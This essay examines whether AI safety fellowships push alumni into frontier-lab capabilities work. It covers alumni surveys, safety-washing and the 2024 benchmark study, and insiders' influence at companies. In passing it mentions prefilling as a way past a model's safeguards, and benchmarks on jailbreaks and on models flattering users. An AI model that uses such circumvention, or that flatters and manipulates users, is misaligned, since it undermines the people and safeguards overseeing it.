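The 72 alumni who answered were 46% of the total, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and 85 didn't answer. People who have gone into capabilities work may be reluctant to tell a safety programme about it. One respondent had done so. If none of the 85 had, the share among all alumni would be 0.6%. If 10% of them had, it would be about 6%, and if 20% had, it would be over 11%.

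A later comment from someone at MATS suggests that the true figure is towards the upper end. According to the comment, the programme's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role, which puts 11% of this combined group in capabilities. Among the 2024 respondents, the ratio was 56 to one. The newer figure may include later cohorts, whose choices could have been different, so the gap doesn't measure how far the survey was off. It is still a good reason not to quote the 1.4% as if it described all alumni.

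The same commenter argued that eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher is a very good result. They guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten would not be a crazy estimate. Even at ten, eight safety researchers make up for 80 capabilities researchers, and MATS has supplied only one. Another commenter reached a similar conclusion with invented numbers. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers in the world, adding 500 to each group through MATS improves the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1.

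Both arguments assume that safety researchers don't speed AI up. A third person in the discussion disputed this, because alignment methods that work only for today's models may advance capabilities without helping with more powerful ones. If so, some of the eight should be counted as capabilities researchers. The ratio is also a poor measure for anyone worried about acceleration, since the 5% growth in capabilities researchers in the invented example could bring dangerous AI closer even while the ratio improves.

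### Newer counts

In an unsigned review of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) reports a second alumni survey, which it sent out in the third quarter of 2025 and which got 123 responses. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Kidd, puts the number of alumni at about 446. That implies a response rate of roughly 28%, or slightly more if there were fewer alumni when the survey went out. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and says it would treat the results only as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

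The frontier-lab column in a table from the same MATS review looks like a mistake in how someone coded the answers, so it isn't reliable evidence for either side. It lists between 50% and 100% of the respondents in each cohort as working at a frontier lab, which would be the critics' best evidence if it were correct. But the table also lists 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives that share as 50% to 80% or more.

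MATS also reported on a smaller group, the 36 people who stayed on in spring 2024 for an extension of the winter 2023–24 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. These figures don't distinguish a job on Anthropic's alignment team from a job at a nonprofit.

Christopher Clay reviewed the career profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, probably in the summer of 2025, instead of surveying them. The group included 218 people from MATS and 118 from GovAI. When a commenter asked how many worked for frontier companies, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the movement into frontier companies that critics worry about.

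Clay describes his results as directional. He produced them quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, and judged by eye who worked in AI safety. The 647 include people still in a fellowship who had not yet had a chance to take a job, which lowers the figure. The programmes also differ. Several of the nine train people for policy, and one, Tarbell, trains journalists, who are unlikely to join a pretraining team. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would be 14% of the MATS people in the data. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the share among engineers could be much higher than the overall 4.5%.

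The successes that fellowships claim should not be added up, because two programmes may each count the same person's job at a company. In his data, 139 of the 647 people, more than a fifth, had done at least one other fellowship.

People who train for governance seem to end up in a wider range of places. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. Recent fellows have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute and several think tanks, but also to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI doesn't give the share for each employer, though it could probably work this out from its first full database of what alumni do afterwards.

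In 2026 GovAI also opened a track for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work, because the field wants more such staff. These skills would suit a think tank, but also most capabilities-adjacent roles at a frontier company, so the fellows' careers will be worth following.

Other programmes publish less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them, including one run by Anthropic. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% (58 out of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. Any of these figures could include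 jobs at frontier companies.

Only two of the 17 programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Kidd replied that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS, but these aren't public. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which included a response rate but no comparison group.

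### Employer, team, task and alternative

Judging whether a fellowship graduate is helping to build more powerful AI requires knowing their employer, team, and daily work, and what they would have done otherwise. Published counts mostly report one or two of these.

| Count | Employer | Team | Actual task | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | Not published | Not published | Broad category | Partly, by alumni's own guess |
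| Clay's profiles | Frontier company or not | Safety team or not | No | No |
| GovAI alumni | Examples only | No | Governance or not | No |
| Habryka's spreadsheets | Anthropic or not | No | No | No |
| Olson's headcount | Four companies | Safety or not | No | No |

A person's employer alone is a poor guide to the work they do, and even their team isn't always enough. The MATS graduate who joined Hubinger's team and the one on the pretraining team have the same employer, but almost nobody who worries about acceleration would judge their jobs alike. One of the three alumni in the correction worked on alignment and pretraining at the same time, so either category would have been accurate.

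Clay excluded people "explicitly on the safety teams" from his count of 30. Someone who studies model welfare or the economic effects of AI is not obviously on a safety team, so he may have counted such people along with product engineers. Critics and supporters of the broad agenda disagree about precisely these research jobs, and his figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

A team's name may also be a poor guide to what its members do. At frontier companies, testing a new safety method and building it into a product are usually separate jobs. The companies tend to fill the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so fellowship graduates are more likely to start in research. That should reassure critics somewhat, but InstructGPT and WebGPT were research too, so a research job doesn't rule out contributing to products.

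What people would have done otherwise is the hardest of the four to find out. MATS put this question to participants in its winter 2023–24 programme, who could give more than one answer. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment (21%). Independent research with a mentor and taking classes were each chosen by 13%.

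The effect of a fellow later joining Anthropic depends on what they would otherwise have done. Work outside the companies loses a person if the fellow would have done independent research, but not if they would have written software for an online shop. In the second case, safety research gains a person if the fellow joins an alignment team, though a critic of acceleration might still object that the company gains one too.

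People who take part in these programmes may also have been heading into the field already. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. If so, MATS deserves little of the credit or blame for where they ended up.

Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to get good people into safety careers faster, and that many of its alumni did get jobs because of the programme. He gave the example of a researcher at Anthropic. This is a success for MATS, but Elmore, who called EA's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic, would presumably cite the same case as proof of that.

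Whether the company gained anything depends on whom it would have hired instead. According to Thomas-Walters, none of the 17 programmes has published anything on this, and finding out would mean asking the employers. The closest evidence she found is from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired a candidate it hadn't otherwise been considering. These cases are evidence that a recommendation can change who gets a job, but they don't show how good the next-best candidate was.

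### People who start companies

A survey of jobs at frontier companies misses people who start their own companies. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and many people in AI safety use its data. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise jobs, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy.

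None of the counts above would include the three men, because they weren't known as fellowship graduates and their employer isn't a frontier AI company. But agents need these practice environments to get better at office work, so a small firm that supplies them may do more to advance capabilities than a junior engineer at Anthropic does. If a few founders matter this much, a count that weights everyone equally will understate acceleration.

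Mechanize is weaker evidence about the broad agenda. Its founders didn't present the company as work on AI character, digital minds or any other cause on MacAskill's list. They argued that automation would make people enormously richer. The safety community may bear some blame for giving them skills and contacts, but a community that cared only about misalignment could have given them the same.

Some people trained in AI safety start organizations outside the frontier companies. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research group Timaeus, thinks MATS brought the group's research agenda forward by more than a year. A count of company jobs also leaves out these founders, who are the kind of result fellowships most hope for.

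### A comparison nobody has made

No published data compare people drawn in by the broad agenda with people who came for alignment alone. The existing counts don't record what people cared about when they started. Most are also too early to capture an effect of MacAskill's proposal. The 2024 survey covers people who trained between 2021 and 2023, and the next survey went out in the months before his October 2025 post. These figures work best as a rough baseline from when alignment dominated the field, and they show that some people were already going into pretraining and other non-safety jobs at the companies.

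MATS has some of the data a comparison would need. It asked applicants to its summer 2026 programme to rank the risks from AI, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a reference order (MATS, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*). The score isn't much use here because it measures agreement with MATS, but the rankings could show who put takeover by a misaligned AI first and who was more worried about something else. Applicants may have written what they thought MATS wanted to read, so it would be better to ask again in confidence after admission, and to ask which company jobs each person would refuse.

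MATS also scores applicants' research and technical skills, so a study could compare people who are about equally employable, but their mentors may also influence where they go to work. In January 2026 Kidd named Patrick Butlin of Eleos AI and Kyle Fish of Anthropic as MATS mentors for research on digital minds, alongside many alignment researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Fellows who work with Fish and then join Anthropic may have followed him there, just as an alignment fellow might follow a mentor on the alignment team. A fair study would make separate comparisons for fellows whose mentors work at AI companies and fellows whose mentors don't.

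Two years later, someone who hasn't seen the rankings could look up where each person works. They would record the employer, team and task separately, and ask each person what other offers they had. Publishing the definitions beforehand would make it harder to count an awkward job as safety work afterwards.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 5% of the people who came for alignment take company jobs outside the safety teams, which is close to Clay's estimate, and that the true figure for people with broader concerns is 10%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 430 people in each group:

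(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

MATS made only about 120 offers for summer 2026, but Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year. If the programmes pooled their data, and at least a fifth of these people had come mainly for something other than alignment, there would be enough people in that group.

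Thomas-Walters instead proposes comparing people a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be about equally good, so a difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026, and the programmes already have the scores and contact details of those they turned down. One commenter pointed out that a controlled comparison might even show that a programme reduces the number of people who go into capabilities work. That would be important, but it would show the effect of fellowships rather than the effect of how broad their agendas are.

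Kidd raised two objections to a stricter version of her proposal, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants. He said that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort could do real harm when there may be only a few years left before AGI. Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at earlier applicants wouldn't require anyone to take a fellow they hadn't chosen.

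The other objection is harder to answer. A commenter from ML4Good said that in a cohort of fifteen, three people often matter more than the other twelve combined, and that these three would never be close to the cutoff. A few people probably also cause most of the harm. A handful of researchers developed RLHF, and we would have learned nothing about them from a study of borderline applicants.

The cleanest test of the agenda's own effect would be a randomised trial. MacAskill wants EA's introductory courses to give more of their time to the newer causes. Organisers could randomly assign discussion groups to the new or old version, then follow both for a few years. Introductory courses don't depend on scarce mentors, so Kidd's objection wouldn't apply. But few people who take such a course ever join a frontier company. If the wider course raised that share from 2% to 3%, detecting the change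 would take about 3,800 people in each version. Organisers would probably have to ask participants which jobs they intend to apply for instead, and people don't always do what they intend.

Looking again at the people Clay has already found would be much quicker. He has offered to revisit his estimate of about 30 fellows in frontier company jobs outside the safety teams, and he shares the data with researchers on request. Someone could sort those jobs into pretraining, product, policy, welfare and so on, check when each person joined, and ask them why. Thirty interviews couldn't prove that the broad agenda caused anything, but if nearly all of these people were engineers who had joined before 2025 out of concern about misalignment, the critics would need other evidence.

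## Do companies gain legitimacy from the people they hire?

A company may gain legitimacy from employing respected safety researchers, which a count of jobs doesn't measure. The company might recruit engineers more easily, earn more trust from governments and customers, and face less outside criticism. There is some evidence for the recruiting benefit, very little for greater trust, and mixed evidence on outside criticism.

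Critics often call all of this safety-washing, which means presenting work or an organisation as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce it.

### Where the word comes from

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the word in its title as an AI counterpart to "greenwashing". Its example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and spends little on it, but many millions on television advertisements about it. (The figures come from a book hostile to Chevron, but Scholl checked that the preserve and the advertisements exist.) As alignment attracted more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped with it. One start-up was already training models to operate other software and calling this the "safest path to general intelligence".

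Scholl made the word popular but didn't invent it. A commenter remembered people in AI ethics using it in 2018, mostly on Twitter.

Scholl's other example was hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that these signs help the environment slightly and that some of the people who put them up really care, but suspected that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper. So even in the original account, washing can do a little good and involve sincere people.

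A few months later, *Beware safety-washing* described a version that involves jobs, in which a company starts a safety team and shows it to journalists but gives it little power. The post warned that people may then go to work for a harmful company because they don't realise it is harmful. If that happens, safety-washing both results from recruitment and leads to more of it.

The people doing the work can be fooled too, even when no frontier company misleads them. One of Scholl's commenters left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee in the European Parliament, and later decided that the real aim had been to do something that looked like AI safety. Most of the people this commenter met in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake, and justified their work as "field-building" or as a way to gain skills and influence.

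### Does anyone have to mean it?

In August 2025 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic encouraged people to apply to the company's fellowship for safety researchers, which led to an argument in the replies about safety-washing. One reader objected that two papers from the previous round weren't about safety. One described a way to train models on tasks without supplying the right answers, and according to its summary, the method could improve the training of frontier models.

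Another commenter thought it was a good ratio if a sixth of the projects ended up outside safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities, since research often changes direction and capabilities get about thirty times as much investment as safety. The first reader answered that selling capabilities research as safety research was surely a central example of safety-washing, but later added that the researchers probably hadn't done it on purpose. The other commenter replied that safety-washing, like first-degree murder, can't be accidental.

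Oliver Habryka thought this was plainly wrong. He argued that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheme, and that even the statisticians who worked for tobacco companies probably found a way to see their work as honest. He used "safety-washing" to mean research skewed by a company's incentives, so that the researchers' mistakes tend to benefit their employer.

A commenter who knew several of the researchers considered this a personal attack. They pointed out that tobacco scientists hadn't usually spent years in a movement against smoking before they joined, and that if people at Anthropic were knowingly putting on a show, some true believer would have quit and said so. Habryka replied that he had talked to people who would describe Anthropic that way but kept quiet, partly because of agreements they had signed. He acknowledged that Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to enforce these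 agreements. He also thought silence was weak evidence, because many people had known that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was reckless and few had said so publicly.

A definition of "washing" that doesn't require intent to mislead is more useful here. Intent matters a great deal for how much to blame researchers, but much less for the effect on an applicant or a lawmaker, who gets the same false impression either way. However, researchers disagree about what makes AI safe, whereas anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, so a critic could use this definition to call any research they think useless "washing". To support Habryka's charge, a critic would have to show that mistakes across several papers consistently favour the company.

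### The benchmark test of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. They examined benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and asked whether a model could score better on safety ones simply by being more capable.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and measured how well that ranking correlated with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100%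 means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of AI that outperforms people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
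| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Resistance to flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report a better score and call it progress on safety, "intentionally or not". The tests used older models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the exact figures are out of date.

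The results don't suggest that a narrow agenda protects people from safety-washing. Alignment with human preferences and the supervision of very capable AI are central to the narrow agenda, and both correlated strongly with model capabilities. OpenAI's InstructGPT fits this pattern, since its main success was that people preferred its answers. Sycophancy, which belongs to work on AI character, got worse as models became more capable, so a company couldn't claim progress on it just by training a larger model.

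The method can't be applied directly to jobs. Ren and colleagues could compare dozens of models on each benchmark, but there aren't dozens of companies that differ only in whether they employ a certain safety researcher. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing models can also still be useful for work on a single model. The Brier score, which rewards forecasts for both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, but a researcher can still use it to compare two ways of correcting one model's overconfidence. So we can't judge whether an employee's work is useful from the benchmark they favour.

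The test also doesn't measure the legitimacy a company gains from hiring someone. A researcher whose work doesn't advance capabilities at all would do very well on it and might, for the same reason, give the company more legitimacy than any other hire.

Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. People could likewise assume that a job is safety work because of the team it belongs to or the reputation of that team's leader.

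### Easier recruitment

The recruiting benefit got attention in May 2024, when Jan Leike, co-leader of the OpenAI "superalignment" team that was supposed to find ways to control much more powerful AI, left the company. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and within weeks he joined Anthropic to do nearly the same work. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) concluded that a company's commitment to safety might become an important factor in hiring, when experienced researchers could reportedly earn as much as $10 million. Lazzaro thought Anthropic had benefited most so far.

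Lazzaro argued from cases and gave no hiring figures. Leike is also an unusual case, since someone who works only on safety has an obvious reason to care how an employer treats it. It is less clear whether an engineer who trains models would turn down a better offer for the same reason.

In a similar case, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in the New York Times. According to CNN (2026), she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. The next month she was among the founding hires of Anthropic's new institute. AI persuasion is on MacAskill's list of causes, so a concern from the broad agenda led her out of one frontier company, and she then joined another. The critics' claim that broad concerns bring people into the industry doesn't quite fit her, because she was already in it.

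Reputation doesn't guarantee that people stay, though. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that in the same week as Hitzig's resignation, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". By the summer, leading companies were finding it almost as hard to keep top researchers as to hire them, even with enormous pay and computing resources. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) explains that these researchers can choose among companies with different cultures, missions and technical resources. Their moves alone don't show how much mission matters to them.

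Hubinger's post is better evidence of how a safety programme helps a company recruit. He said the fellowship was probably Anthropic's main source of recruits for safety roles. This benefits the company, but a critic of acceleration would worry more if a reputation for safety also attracted people to build models.

Companies could gain legitimacy from the safety-minded people they hire if those hires become a reason to recommend the company to capabilities engineers. One AI safety writer reasons this way. The writer thinks it is bad that Anthropic is trying to build superintelligence, but would like people who can't be persuaded to do anything other than capabilities work to do it there, with Google DeepMind as second choice, because both companies have safety teams and many staff who care about safety.

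That advice only redistributes people who would work on capabilities anyway. Suppose a company makes offers to 400 engineers, and its reputation for safety raises the share who accept from 50% to 55%. The company gains 20 engineers, but if 18 of them would otherwise have joined a competitor, the industry gains only two. Someone who fears that any company will build dangerous AI should care mainly about those two engineers, while someone who fears that the wrong company will build it first should care about all 20.

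A reputation for safety may also help engineers manage doubts about their work. One of Scholl's commenters expected safety-washing to have this effect on capabilities researchers. If so, it could keep people in the industry who would otherwise leave, and hiring data wouldn't show why they stayed.

### Credibility with governments and customers

The companies want to look safe. Ren and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind reported its results on part of a social bias test as a measure of safety. The test's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with general ability. This is evidence of what DeepMind wanted people to believe, but not that any customer or official believed it.

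Employing safety researchers can also damage a company's credibility. OpenAI presented the superalignment team as vital, but the team lasted less than a year, according to Lazzaro. Its leaders' departures attracted more attention than they would have if OpenAI had never announced the team.

Governments also differ in the kind of reputation they value. At the Paris summit on AI in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, began by saying that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. An official who shares that attitude won't trust a company more for employing people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

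A connection with effective altruism may even be a handicap. MacAskill thinks the movement will be controversial whatever it does, and mentions the right's reaction to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and the technology industry's reaction to Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED that she doesn't identify with the movement's terminology and had the impression it was a bit outdated. She probably wouldn't have said that if she thought the connection impressed the public. The company could still gain from having respected safety researchers, as long as people don't associate them too closely with effective altruism.

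The critics' best argument would be a case where a company's reputation for safety helped it weaken a law. They have accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of wrongly claiming that New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, would hurt small companies. Even if the accusation is fair, it doesn't show that safety staff made the difference. That would take evidence that legislators believed Clark because of Anthropic's reputation, such as a lawmaker citing the company's safety work as a reason to prefer its version of a bill. A survey asking officials to judge the same proposal with and without a safety-minded company's name on it would also help.

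### Fewer outside critics

Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) jokingly compared AI safety to a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. In a more recent forum discussion, someone made a similar comparison with biology, where few effective altruists start companies that make viruses in order to contain them better than competitors would.

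Besides being reluctant to criticise their friends, members of a community may come to see the company's success as their own. A commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* listed nine recent achievements to show that the movement still gets things done, including Anthropic's position at the frontier of AI, "with ongoing EA influence". Someone who counts the company among the movement's achievements has a reason to hope that the company's critics are wrong.

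When Hubinger asked what Anthropic should do differently, one commenter answered that the company may be harming the field simply by employing so much of its talent. The commenter worried that an employer influences what people notice in ways that are hard to detect, even when they are trying to stay honest and work on what matters. The commenter didn't accuse anyone of acting badly by taking a job there.

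This is plausible, but the replies to Hubinger's question suggest that hiring hasn't silenced the critics. People urged Anthropic to stop pushing the frontier of capabilities, to call on governments to stop AGI development, and to plan how it could survive a long pause on other income. Hubinger had said that he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private, so critics could tell the company what they thought but couldn't easily find out whether anyone had acted on it.

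Resignations are also mixed evidence. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, charged that both companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). An earlier Fortune report (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until then, and that most had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, or they may have been more reluctant to complain.

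Coxon's departure also shows that safety staff can withdraw the credibility they bring to a company. His warning carried weight because he had worked at the companies he was describing. Two people still at Anthropic, including Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. An outside activist could have made the same claims for years without getting such support.

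### Livelihoods and the case for a pause

Wei Dai objected to MacAskill that people whose "identities, livelihoods, and social status" depend on having solutions will find it hard to support a pause. This objection applies even to people who never work for a company. Besides AI welfare, Dai gave two more examples of problems that people may be unable to solve in time without a long pause. The first is that the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists. The second is that protecting people from manipulation by AI may first require working out how philosophy makes progress.

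MacAskill replied that the first months of a slowdown are worth the most. He also thought that Dai should have asked how much good people could expect to do, rather than whether they could reduce each risk to an acceptable level. He listed ways to make progress without slowing down, such as training AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, agreeing that AI systems must obey the law, and checking models for hidden loyalties.

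MacAskill's reply doesn't answer the point about livelihoods. He was explaining how much a pause is worth, while Dai was asking whether people with a stake in their own solutions would support one. Dai said his point doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. The reply would help if people in the new fields were biased only against very long pauses, because on MacAskill's figures a movement that still supported a one-year slowdown would lose little. But someone who believes they already have a good solution may see no need for even a one-year slowdown. Dai also doubted that AI systems could make up for lost time, because people would have to judge the systems' answers, and it might be easier for them to produce answers that sound right than answers that are right.

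Still, Dai could be right about the bias and MacAskill right about the agenda. In Dai's illustration with four problems, a ten-year pause raised the chance of solving each one from 50% to 75%, and the chance of solving all four from about 6% to 32%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pause has a 20% chance of happening, and that the growth of the new fields cuts this to 10%. The overall chance of success falls from about 11% to 9%. The new fields would make up for that if their work raised the chance of solving each problem without a pause from 50% to 55%:

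0.1 × 0.75⁴ + 0.9 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.11

A good research field might manage that. But if people in the new fields only believe they have raised the odds, the movement has given up half its chance of a pause for nothing. Dai fears this kind of overconfidence.

The strength of the bias probably depends on what a person would lose in a pause. A pause could cost an employee at a frontier company their salary and a lot of equity, while a philosopher at a university would lose nothing and might get another decade of work on the same question. It also matters whether a person is known for having an answer or for showing that a question is still open. Researchers known for arguing that nobody can yet tell whether AI systems are conscious would find it easy to support a pause. These influences aren't specific to the broad agenda, since someone known for a solution to alignment would face the same temptation.

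### Credibility that a company earns

A company can also earn a good reputation. If Anthropic treats its safety researchers better than OpenAI did, Leike's move rewarded good conduct and gave OpenAI a reason to do better. Employees can push companies to compete on safety through the same recruiting benefit that critics see as help for a dangerous company. This works only if applicants can tell which company is safer and will leave if they turn out to be wrong. *Beware safety-washing* likewise argues that a company has less reason to do safety work if it can be labeled safe without doing it.

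Safety staff sometimes try to raise standards at other companies too. Someone at OpenAI replied to Hubinger's question by raising prefilling, a feature that lets customers write the start of a model's answer and so makes its safeguards easier to get round. OpenAI had switched it off for safety, even though customers liked the extra control. The commenter urged Anthropic to do the same, because the longer some companies kept the feature, the more likely the others were to give up restricting it. Another commenter thought the measure's benefits didn't justify its drawbacks. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said its filters could cope with prefilling. Nobody changed a policy in that exchange, but the people involved understood the technical details and could argue about them in public, which would have been hard if neither company employed anyone who cared.

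Hiring critics also brings their criticism into the company. Hubinger's job included looking for mistakes in Anthropic's approach to safety, and he was free enough to agree with Coxon in public. But a commenter doubted that his team would ever challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy, such as that current models are very unlikely to be plotting against their makers.

### Telling substance from show

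When Scholl's post came out, Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author of the 2024 benchmark paper, had already proposed a remedy for research papers, a questionnaire in which researchers who said their work reduced the risk of extinction would explain how. One commenter had spent about two years on a forecasting platform and had come to think that it didn't matter for alignment. The commenter predicted that researchers would treat the form as a box-ticking exercise, since almost any paper can be made to sound helpful. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack.

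The same is true of claims about jobs, but the company's actions also provide evidence about a job. Four kinds of this evidence are fairly easy to check.

Can anyone whose main duty is safety stop a model's release, and has that person ever done so? The power to advise matters much less, because a company can ignore the advice and release the model anyway. A power that nobody has ever used is also weak evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can dismiss directors who neglect its mission, but Lazzaro noted that it wasn't clear how this would work in practice.

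Safety researchers need computing power to study large models, and the company can't use the same chips for its products. OpenAI didn't keep its promise of 20% for safety research, which shows that the figure that matters is how much the team received. Applicants should also ask what the company counts as safety research, because a large share might mean very little if it includes work to make answers more pleasing.

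**Freedom to publish.** A safety team that publishes only good news may be honest and lucky, or it may be under pressure. Results that embarrass the employer are much better evidence that staff can speak freely, and so are public disagreements by people who keep their jobs. Hubinger's support for Coxon counts in Anthropic's favour, while the agreements that Habryka described count against it. A company could remove some of the doubt by releasing all former employees from any promise not to criticise it.

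Scholl's hotels saved money when guests reused their towels, so the signs asking them to were weak evidence that the owners cared about the environment. Giving up revenue or a lead over competitors is stronger evidence that a company cares about safety. OpenAI's shelved release and Anthropic's delayed training run in 2026 may be examples, if safety was the real reason. Announcing such a decision is also good publicity, so it helps to know whether the company accepted the loss before outsiders were watching.

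These signs don't show whether the research is any good, since a team with plenty of chips and a veto could still be working on the wrong problem. The signs are also easier to check from inside a company than from outside, so someone with a job offer could ask current and former employees when the safety team last won a decision that cost the company money.

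## Can people inside change what a company does?

Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it could go. He joined even though he wrote, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), that the technology such companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. His case is a good place to start because the broad agenda makes jobs like his more attractive, and because he described his doubts at greater length than his reasons for joining.

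### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith was attracted mainly by the chance to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He also raised a serious objection to this work. Anyone can write a rule that tells an AI not to take over the world, but it is hard to build an AI that follows its rules. Most of the danger therefore comes from systems that disobey, and a better document may not help with those.

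He replied that an AI could cause a disaster by doing exactly what the document says, that much behaviour is neither clearly obedient nor clearly disobedient, and that the document's content may affect how well a model learns to follow it. He added that the document also matters for dangers other than misalignment, such as people using AI to seize power. Only this last point depends on the broad agenda. Someone who cared only about misalignment could have taken the job for the other reasons, so the agenda strengthened his case but wasn't essential to it.

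Carlsmith also wanted to see frontier AI development from the inside, after years of writing about it from a distance. He was finishing a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and at Anthropic he could find out what his ideas had missed and work with the people most likely to try them. He expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay. One reader, Tobias Häberli, hoped he would share some of what he learned, because people outside Anthropic find it hard to judge how far to trust the company.

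Whether he can do so depends on what he is free to publish, which he settled with the company before he joined. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes about his own work there, the subject he'll know best from the inside. He can publish anything else, including on AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he'll keep the company's communications staff informally updated. Still, those staff saw his post before he published it, and the published version included the warning about extinction.

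### His doubts about the company

Carlsmith thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He doesn't think new medicines and economic growth justify the risk, and he thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence. In his view, the only argument that could justify building it now is that someone else will build it anyway.

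He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study alignment on the newest models and share the results, publish evidence of danger that people will believe, and support regulation with some authority. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is wary of expecting the company to do any of these things when the cost to its business would be large, which is when influence from inside would matter most.

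He also doesn't think he has to settle whether Anthropic is good for the world. A recruit usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one tends to do harm. There are exceptions, and he thinks some people he knows are doing worthwhile safety work at companies he trusts much less than Anthropic.

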